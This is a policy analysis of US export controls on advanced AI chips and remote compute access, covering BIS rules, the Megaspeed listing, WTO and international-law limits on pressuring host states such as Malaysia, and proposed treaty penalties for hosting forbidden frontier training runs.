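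BIS could also restrict remote users in a less disputed way, by attaching conditions to its licences. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, made applicants certify that the recipient would screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A recipient has to accept such terms to get the chips, but they don't apply to the many data centres that received their chips without needing a licence.

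Past rentals are more sharply disputed. BIS claims that an older rule already covered a data centre's main remote user, based on the wording of section 744.23, which since November 2023 has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

BIS considers a company the main user of a site if it uses more than half of the site's computing power. This test can cover operators that section 744.24 does not. If a small site has 200 B200s and rents 150 of them to a Chinese company, it provides only 5.4 million TPP, less than half of the new threshold. But the Chinese company uses three quarters of the site, so by BIS's account the supplier needed a licence to deliver the chips.

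The wording gives some support to BIS's reading. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and when an operator buys a cluster that a single Chinese customer will fill, it is natural to say that the operator bought the chips for that customer. BIS's own conduct is evidence against the reading. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies might require a licence if the supplier knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use. That condition would have been unnecessary for many of the data centres concerned if a licence was already compulsory whenever a Chinese company was the main user. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the 2023 requirement at some length but mentioned neither remote users nor a 50% test.

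Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had been there all along without anyone noticing. BIS's interpretation is possible, but a company reading the regulations in 2024 would have had little chance of guessing it. This matters because American courts can refuse to uphold a penalty when the accused had no fair notice of how an agency understood its own rule. Companies that report themselves, as BIS has asked, would earn some leniency if BIS is right, but if BIS is wrong they would be reporting lawful conduct as a violation.

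Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version, which the Senate hasn't passed. The bill lapses if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

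The law firm Latham & Watkins says the bill would expand BIS's authority, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says it aims to clarify that export controls can cover some foreign access to computers in the United States. BIS's lobbying for the bill supports the first description, though an agency may also want a law to confirm authority it believes it already has. Either way, the bill's coverage of American data centres would be new, because the Remote Access Rule leaves them out.

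Courts may not settle the question of BIS's authority soon. The usual lawsuit is barred, so the question would most likely reach a court only if BIS charged a supplier or operator with a violation and the accused disputed its authority. A 2024 Supreme Court decision would help the accused, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But an operator in Johor that depends on getting Nvidia's next chip has little to gain from fighting such a case, even if it would win.

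### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore, with computing equipment in Malaysia. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the next two years. By October 2025 the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round export controls, and Singapore's police were investigating the company too. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

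The suspicion could refer to two kinds of conduct. Sending the chips to China without a licence would be an offence under any reading of American law. Keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese companies would have been an offence before November 2026 only if BIS is right about section 744.23, or if there was another violation, such as military use. BIS could list Megaspeed without deciding which had occurred, because a listing requires only reasonable cause.

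Officials disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on the list. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted it listed for months, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. President Trump said there were two views, one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and that both were acceptable.

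On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule, which could help it answer its critics. BIS announced the rule three days later and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed the work, which suggests that Commerce hadn't been its strongest supporter.

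Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, believes that the controversy drove the decision. It probably explains why the rule came out that week, but it can't explain why the government wanted such a rule, since the House had voted to restrict remote access ten months earlier and Commerce had been working on the issue before the controversy began.

BIS listed Megaspeed and six affiliates on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, but did not apply Footnote 4 to them. McGuire suggested that this was either an oversight or a deliberate way of softening the listing. The omission probably matters little for advanced chips, but Megaspeed may still be able to buy networking chips and other foreign-made equipment that no other American rule covers.

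The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, so Megaspeed can go on renting out the chips it has already installed unless another control applies, such as section 744.24 for large Chinese customers. Malaysia can do more about those chips than the United States can. The day after the listing, its trade ministry said that it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. This advice is weaker than a ban, but an operator that follows it could shut down any servers that Megaspeed keeps in its building.

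## What can be done to the host state, and is it lawful?

The United States can't itself close a data centre in Malaysia, so it has to persuade the host state or penalise it for refusing. It does this today to restrict China's developers, not to enforce any international limit on training. Most of the hosts it might pressure have broken no rule of international law.

### From a request to an embargo

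The mildest measure is a request. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. A host can refuse such a request without breaching any obligation.

A deal can make benefits to the host state conditional. In July 2026 the United States gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) easier access to chips, on condition that it made matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Under the rule itself, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), two Emirati AI companies may receive advanced chips without a licence, but they have to apply for approval again if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027. Malaysia accepted a clause on aligning with American export controls in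 the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025.

The next measure is a licence requirement for every buyer in a country. BIS imposed one in October 2023, after seeing Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through third countries. It extended its chip controls to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the total at 43 countries. How much trade this stops depends on how officials judge the licence applications.

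A quota leaves less discretion because it fixes the amount. The US government has written quotas for host countries only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It also has a quota for China, in force since January 2026, under which shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, according to the licence terms in the Federal Register.

BIS can also lower a country's export-control status, which affects far more than chips. In December 2021 it moved Cambodia into Group D:5, citing China's growing military influence there. If BIS did the same to Malaysia, it would by default refuse advanced chips to any Malaysian buyer. Malaysian companies would also become restricted customers everywhere, so a Kuala Lumpur bank that rented chips in Singapore would count towards the operator's 12 million TPP.

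Import restrictions hurt exporters who have nothing to do with computing. In August 2025 the United States put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, and it withdrew the tariff in February 2026. This is the nearest precedent for taxing Malaysian furniture because of what happens in a data centre in Johor, since both measures penalise a country for its dealings with a third party.

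The most severe measure short of force is a general embargo, such as the one the United States imposed on Nicaragua in 1985. The US government hasn't threatened any country with an embargo for hosting AI training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued this rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

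| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the UAE | A cap on chips for each country |
| 3 | Group D:5 and Macau | Refusal of nearly all licences |

The basic cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives

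790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The chips allowed under the cap would have drawn about 62 megawatts, assuming eight chips and 10 kilowatts per server. Johor alone now has more than 2,300 megawatts of contracted data-centre capacity, so the chips would have used less than 3% of it.

Several kinds of purchase didn't count towards the cap. A buyer could order about 1,700 H100s a year under an exception for small quantities. Data-centre companies could apply for a separate authorisation. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes two versions of this authorisation, one with a limit for each country and the other with limits on how a company spread its computing power around the world. An American company with the worldwide version could place at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country.

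Exporters never had to comply with these limits, because in May 2025, just before the compliance date, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS planned to keep licence requirements for most Gulf states and lift them for other countries. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives India and Malaysia as examples of countries for which the requirements would be lifted. Eighteen months later, BIS imposed a new requirement on Malaysia.

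In between, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese companies had used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the test still applied.

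BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026, as part of the Remote Access Rule. It removed the tiers and the caps but kept a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That worldwide scope was the repealed rule's broadest claim of American jurisdiction, and it was meant to support the limits that BIS removed.

### The licence requirement for five countries

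Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them between companies inside one of those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Suppliers had 30 days to finish deliveries already on their way, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

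This requirement is separate from the 12 million TPP threshold in section 744.24. It applies to purchases of any size, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. A Brazilian hospital that wants one server with eight H100s needs a licence unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the same hospital could have used the exception for small quantities, which BIS has abolished. For small buyers in these five countries, the current rule is stricter than the one it replaced.

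BIS reviews each application case by case. National Law Review lists what it considers:

- the effect on US national security and foreign policy
- how effective the country's own export controls are
- how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement

A control on a company's purchases also puts pressure on its government when the company's licence depends on what the government does. A Thai operator can't set its government's export controls or make it cooperate with BIS, so it could check every customer carefully and still lose its licence because Thai officials wouldn't share customs records.

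On paper, the review policy also gives an ordinary buyer in a country listed over missile technology concerns a better starting position than one in Singapore. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for most applications from Groups D:1 and D:4, and Group D:4 exists because of those concerns. BIS gives the five countries no such presumption.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, provided the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. The report covers the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and its TPP. Suppose two operators in Johor, one owned by an American cloud company and the other Malaysian, each order 5,000 B300s. The American-owned operator can take delivery as soon as the chips are ready, but the Malaysian one has to wait for BIS to decide on a licence, which it may refuse.

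The security argument for the difference is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine an American parent and subpoena its records. But an American operator can rent chips to Chinese customers as easily as a Malaysian operator can, which is why section 744.24 applies to both. If monthly reports are enough to manage the risk with American operators, BIS could have offered trusted local operators the same arrangement. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. When it announced the rule, BIS also committed to the global adoption of American technology, so security was probably not the only consideration.

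The rule also restricts chip designers from the five countries. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and the rule removes two ways for a factory or packaging company to rebut that presumption for these designers' chips. The designers now generally need BIS approval or authorisation. Holland & Knight points out that the changes also disrupt designers in Israel, which isn't one of the five.

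### The United Arab Emirates

The November rule also carries over an existing licence requirement for the UAE, which has been under the chip controls since October 2023 because it was in Group D:4. When BIS moved the UAE to the more trusted Group A:5 in July 2026, it expressly kept the requirement, which would otherwise have lapsed. Holland & Knight describes the requirement as new, but A&O Shearman traces it to the July rule.

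The UAE's terms are better than those of the five countries. Its government agencies can receive chips without a licence, as can the two Emirati companies and eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries. Other buyers have a presumption of approval. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is still subject to section 744.24, because approval under the July rule doesn't override controls based on end use.

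### What BIS threatens if a country tolerates evasion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider what to do about them. It says such a country could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower export-control status, and the people and companies involved could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans.

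The term "tolerate" is undefined, so BIS could apply it to a government that fails to prosecute smugglers, lets operators ignore section 744.24, or declines to let American officials inspect a site. The last case has a precedent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a 2022 rule that let the United States tighten controls on companies whose governments prevent such checks.

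BIS can carry out four of the five threats under export-control law. Import restrictions generally need a decision by the president or another department. The legal basis for them narrowed in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for the tariff on India, doesn't authorise tariffs. The president can still use the act to take the more drastic step of blocking imports.

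Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 also allows tariffs, on goods whose import threatens national security, and BIS carries out the investigations. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows them in response to unfair foreign practices that burden American commerce. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the US has applied both to semiconductors, with Section 301 aimed at China's industrial policy. Neither was written to punish a country for renting out chips, so the US would have to argue that lax supervision in Johor creates a security threat from imports or burdens American commerce.

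The existing 25% tariff on advanced chips, in force since 15 January 2026, raises money from sales to China and isn't a penalty on any host state. President Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of certain chip sales to China. Those chips have to pass through the United States for testing, where they would presumably incur the tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

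### Refusing to sell

Retorsion is the term in international law for an unfriendly but lawful act, such as recalling an ambassador or cutting off voluntary aid. A state may resort to it without showing that anyone has wronged it.

Refusing to sell chips is usually retorsion too, because customary law gives no country a right to another's goods. The International Court of Justice took this view in *Nicaragua v. United States*, after Washington had stopped aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and then banned trade altogether. The court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs, but it found that the embargo breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

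Whether a measure against a host state is lawful depends on what the United States has promised that state. The United States and all five countries on the BIS list belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids members to restrict exports to one another through quotas, licences or similar measures, but it allows export taxes.

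A licence system can breach Article XI even if officials eventually approve most applications. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's delays of up to three months in licensing semiconductor exports were themselves a restriction on trade. On that reasoning, BIS's case-by-case review for Malaysia needs an exception to be lawful, and so would country caps like those in the AI Diffusion Rule. China made a similar argument in December 2022, when it began a WTO dispute over American chip controls. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to review.

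### Answering a breach with a breach

A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if it did not respond to another state's wrong. Suppose a host knowingly let a foreign military unit train a model to attack a neighbour's power grid, and the attack took place. The neighbour might suspend an aviation treaty under which the host's airlines land at its airports. Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set out when the host's own breach excuses the suspension.

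Article 49 lets an injured state act only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make it comply. Article 50 rules out force and violations of fundamental human rights. Under Article 51, the response must be in proportion to the injury. Under Article 52, the neighbour must call on the host to meet its obligations, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate before suspending the treaty. It may still take urgent steps to protect its rights. Under Article 53, the neighbour must stop once the host complies.

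A state's response to a genuine wrong is still unlawful if it is disproportionate. After Hungary breached a treaty by abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

The United States would not meet Article 49's requirements for countermeasures against Malaysia or Thailand today. A host that lets a Chinese company train an ordinary commercial model breaches no obligation to the United States, so the United States has no grounds for a countermeasure. Even if the training had injured a third country, the United States would not be the injured state. Article 54 leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf.

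### Import bans, tariffs and the security exception

The same treaty that governs export controls also governs restrictions on imports from a host state. Article XI forbids import bans too, Article II forbids tariffs above the maximum a member has agreed to, and Article I forbids treating one member's goods worse than another's. A special tariff on Malaysian goods could breach both Article I and Article II, and the United States would have to defend it under Article XXI, the security exception.

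Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. The two relevant here are trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies.

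A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It defined emergencies to include latent armed conflict and heightened tension or crisis, but not ordinary political and economic disputes. A member could largely decide what its security required, but it had to act in good faith, and its measure had to be plausibly related to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency.

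In December 2022 panels applied similar reasoning to the United States' 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and ruled against it in separate cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. They found that worldwide overproduction of the two metals was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Hong Kong, but found no emergency, partly because relations continued in many other areas.

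The outcome for the chip licence requirement is uncertain. American officials could say that Chinese developers help supply China's army, but a rule that also stops a Brazilian hospital from buying a server is hard to describe as a control on military supply. They could instead call the rivalry with China an emergency. Article XXI doesn't expressly require the emergency to involve the country the measure affects, so a crisis with China might justify a control on Malaysia. But the Hong Kong ruling and a trade truce with Beijing both weaken that argument. The exemption for American companies would also invite the accusation that Washington was presenting a commercial interest as a security one, which the *Russia* panel said good faith does not allow.

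A tariff on furniture or rubber gloves would be even harder to defend. A chip control at least keeps chips from someone, whereas a glove tariff would protect security only by pressuring the Malaysian government to supervise its data centres. A panel could easily find that connection too remote.

A ruling against the United States might change little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when American objections to new appointments left it with too few members. A ruling isn't binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it by appealing for as long as the Appellate Body can't hear the appeal. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. Singapore also has a free-trade agreement with the United States, but that agreement's security exception leaves even more to each side's own judgement.

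### Chips that have already left America

When the United States refuses a new delivery of chips, it is making a decision about its own trade. But restricting what a Malaysian company may do with chips it bought last year raises the question of whether American law can govern conduct in another country.

International law distinguishes making rules from enforcing them. A state may not send its inspectors or police into another state without that state's consent. It has more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, provided it has a recognised connection with that conduct. The main connections are territory, the nationality of the person, serious effects at home and threats to the state's security. American law can therefore apply to an American engineer working in Johor, but it can apply to the Malaysian operator who employs her only if the effects or the security threat are strong enough.

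BIS relies instead on where the technology came from. The United States tried this against European allies in 1982 to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia. President Reagan extended export controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality and that international law did not allow control over people abroad merely because they had them. A Dutch court then ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the ban. It found that none of nationality, security or effects justified the American rule. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

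The Europeans' objection applies well to chips already installed. A data centre in Johor that takes on a Chinese bank as a customer acts entirely outside the United States, and a chatbot for bank customers doesn't obviously threaten American security. The case for American jurisdiction is stronger if the customer is a military laboratory, or if the operator agreed to American conditions when it bought the chips. It is weakest if the operator made no such promise and bought its chips before the rule existed.

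BIS claims authority even over some Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors risked breaking American export law, reasoning that their makers had probably used American technology or software without the required permission. Financing, storing or transporting the chips could also break the law, according to Mondaq's account of the new compliance expectations. In Washington's view, then, a host that turned to Huawei to avoid American rules might still be subject to them. Few other governments would accept that a Chinese company needs America's permission to sell to a Malaysian customer.

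The United States can avoid most of these arguments in practice. If a Malaysian operator ignores section 744.24, BIS can refuse the next delivery instead of seizing anything in Johor. That refusal is retorsion under customary law, even if the original order to the operator exceeded American jurisdiction. The WTO objection still applies. The lawfulness of a fine would depend much more on whether BIS had the right to regulate the operator.

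### What the Security Council could add

The UN Security Council could remove much of the legal doubt. If it finds a threat to international peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, Article 41 lets it order economic sanctions that every UN member must carry out. Those duties prevail over other treaties, and the GATT has a specific exception for them. The council could forbid states, including those that have signed no treaty on AI, to host a particular kind of training run or to supply chips to a country that hosts one.

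The UN Security Council has imposed general duties on all states before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to control materials that terrorists and other private groups could use for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution on AI training could follow that model and require host states to identify large customers and the size of their training runs.

Such a resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. China would almost certainly veto penalties on countries for serving Chinese developers. It could vote despite its interest in the outcome, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement but not from decisions on sanctions. A rule covering all frontier training would be fairer to China, but it would also restrict American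 developers, so the United States might veto it.

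## How would penalties work under an international limit on frontier training?

States that wanted to limit frontier training could sign a treaty among themselves without waiting for the Security Council, but it would bind only the states that joined. A country outside the treaty could rent data centres to developers barred from training at home, and the stricter the members were, the more those developers would pay. The host would collect the rent while most of the danger from the finished model fell on other countries, which economists call free-riding.

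The penalties for breaking a limit on frontier training are still only proposals.

### What the proposals would limit and withhold

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes commentary on the text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The paper defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

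Two earlier proposals are looser. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions, not companies or projects. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club built around the United States and its democratic allies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adopts the same kind of limit as the Berkeley draft and discusses how states should relax or leave it.

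| Proposal | Limit | Who verifies | What violators or outsiders face | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for civilian AI, still to be agreed | A new International AI Organization | A ban on their goods that embody AI, and no chips | The organisation certifies; participating states set the standards |
| O'Keefe | Safety standards for frontier models, written into national law | Inspectors from a central body, and other members | Loss of chips, cloud computing and models | Members, by negotiation |
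| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | No chips or chipmaking machines, then sanctions, then force | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Finke | A cap on training compute, with no fixed figure | Left to other work | Sanctions or referral to the Security Council | A new organisation sets the conditions for raising the cap |

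The Berkeley draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the frontier. Even the 2025 run on 2,400 rented chips in Malaysia would have passed it in about 12 days at 40% of peak speed. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 14,000 B200s today would take about 520 in three years, equivalent to some 1,200 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

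*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a limit based on data. It might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data, and the model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A host state would then have to know what was in its tenants' training data as well as how many chips they rented.

Inside member states, the Berkeley draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of connected chips to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold in the American Remote Access Rule is about 47 times as high. Members would refuse by default to sell any AI chips to non-members. A developer from a non-member could still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors would watch the run, although the draft also mentions banning such rentals.

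The draft also covers restricted research that crosses borders. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each member has to stop the part on its own territory. A host outside the treaty might therefore have chips and electricity but struggle to find foreign staff.

O'Keefe would also withhold cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. The United States has already tried withholding models under its existing export law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, and some of the foreigners worked legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. A club that wanted to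 exclude a single host state would need a better way to tell customers apart, or it would exclude its own members' citizens too.

### Penalising the United States or China

The Berkeley draft gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and the article on disputes makes no exception when the accused state is a member. A finding that the United States had broken the limit would therefore need the American vote, as would a surprise inspection of an American site.

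The draft relies more on prevention. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country can refuse, so China could veto a large declared run in Texas and the United States could veto one in Shanghai. Inspections would not catch undeclared runs, so each country would depend on its own intelligence services to find them.

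Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and concludes that "only minor material factors" would bind the great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also describes a more hopeful design in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding the key. Scher and colleagues similarly mention switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's chips. If these worked, they could stop a great power without a tariff or a vote, but both governments would first have to give a rival control over some of their most valuable equipment.

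A great power could also leave lawfully. The Berkeley draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It is hard to see who would make the United States do that. Finke recommends four months' notice because a state outside the treaty might try to catch up. In his scenario, a state that is well behind buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider began training. The shorter period protects members from being overtaken, but gives the remaining members less time to respond when one of them leaves to race ahead.

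### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of them once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators had a similar problem, because a manufacturer could move production to a country that hadn't joined. *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Members were also to ban listed products that contained the chemicals, discourage the export of technology for making them, and stop giving new subsidies or credit for such exports.

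Refusing chips to a host outside a training limit resembles the export ban, because in both cases a few countries make the input and an outsider would struggle to make its own. However, chips already delivered would keep working for years. Chips also have many harmless uses, so members would have to give up many ordinary sales to prevent a few dangerous training runs.

The import rule that Trager, Kreps and Harack propose in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* is harder to copy from the Montreal Protocol. Members would ban goods produced with AI from uncertified jurisdictions anywhere in their supply chains. The ozone negotiators considered a similar ban on goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in a solvent, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. A customs officer would have the same difficulty with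 a car part designed with the help of a forbidden model, since it looks like any other car part. The rule would work better for AI services sold under the developer's own name, but it would still miss some of the most worrying training runs because the proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

Under an exception in Article 4, members may trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-member fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show it. A country that can't or doesn't want to join can therefore avoid the penalty by following the same controls as members. The Berkeley draft has no general exception like this, but it calls for a special arrangement for Taiwan because of its chip factories. It notes that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

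Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. It's hard to say how much the trade ban contributed, because richer members also paid developing countries to switch and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. A developer denied a frontier run has no equally good substitute. O'Keefe proposes an equivalent of the payments, including cash, computing capacity and subsidised access to models, especially for poorer members. He warns that a state might take shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement, which is less of a risk with cash.

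Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and limits on frontier training differ most in how much cheating the world can tolerate. If one small country kept making ozone-depleting chemicals, the ozone layer would recover a little more slowly. But one forbidden training run could cause all the harm that the limit was meant to prevent, because the developer can copy the finished model and send it anywhere.

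### Climate clubs and the uniform tariff

Economists have studied this kind of free-riding most closely in climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts with a simple model in which countries differ only in size. A country acting alone sets a carbon price of

its share of world output × the worldwide damage from one more tonne

Acting alone, a country with 0.4% of world output, about Malaysia's share, would charge 0.4% of the price that is best for the world. Ordinary agreements help little, because as more countries join, each has to do more than it would choose alone and so has more to gain by leaving. In the model's simplest version, only groups of two or three countries are stable. The United States and China would form such a group if they alone agreed to a limit.

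Nordhaus proposes that members of a climate club charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff deliberately has no direct connection with carbon. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* explains that customs officers therefore don't have to work out how much carbon went into each product, as they would under a border tax based on carbon content. A training club could use the same kind of tariff to avoid tracing which goods embody AI, but the tariff would run into the WTO rules that make a special tariff on Malaysian goods hard to defend.

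Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring most countries into the club as long as its carbon price is no more than about $50 a tonne. Above that, membership costs too much. The size of the penalty therefore has to fit the strictness of the rule, and vice versa. Bourany (2024) models a climate club in which a planner chooses the membership, carbon tax and tariff together. A stricter limit on training would probably need a higher tariff, because more developers would look for a host outside the agreement.

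Two of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club are doubtful here. Members have to be able to exclude outsiders without much harm to themselves, but a country that buys many of its components from the host state would hurt its own factories by excluding it. Members also have to want to stay, but one may want to leave once it thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

### When would a host refuse?

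A host that cares only about money will refuse forbidden training if

q × L > R

where R is what the country gains from hosting, L is what it loses if the members penalise it, and q is the chance that they detect the training and carry out the penalty.

Suppose an invented country could earn $3 billion a year from forbidden runs, over and above what lawful tenants would pay for the same data centres. It exports $200 billion a year, divided equally among ten countries. Each country that imposes the club's tariff costs it $600 million a year, or 3% of its sales there. Losing access to the club's chips costs it up to $4 billion a year in other business, less whatever share it can replace from suppliers outside the club. If *n* countries impose the tariff and the host can replace a share *a* of the chips, then in billions of dollars

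L = 0.6 × n + 4 × (1 − a)

With q at one half, the expected loss (q × L) comes to:

| Countries imposing the tariff | No outside chips | Half the chips replaced | All the chips replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.7 billion: refuses | $3.7 billion: refuses | $2.7 billion: hosts |
| 5 | $3.5 billion: refuses | $2.5 billion: hosts | $1.5 billion: hosts |
| 2 | $2.6 billion: hosts | $1.6 billion: hosts | $0.6 billion: hosts |

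Four countries are enough to deter this host if it can't get outside chips. If it can replace half the chips, the club needs seven countries. If it can replace them all, even ten would only make the expected loss equal to the revenue. The table doesn't account for the fact that outside chips also let the host replace worn-out equipment and stay in the hosting business.

This makes China's position very important. A club that included both the United States and China would control nearly all the supply of advanced chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether his club should admit China, and acknowledges that China is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on other countries. If China succeeded and stayed outside the club, the host could move from the left of the table towards the right.

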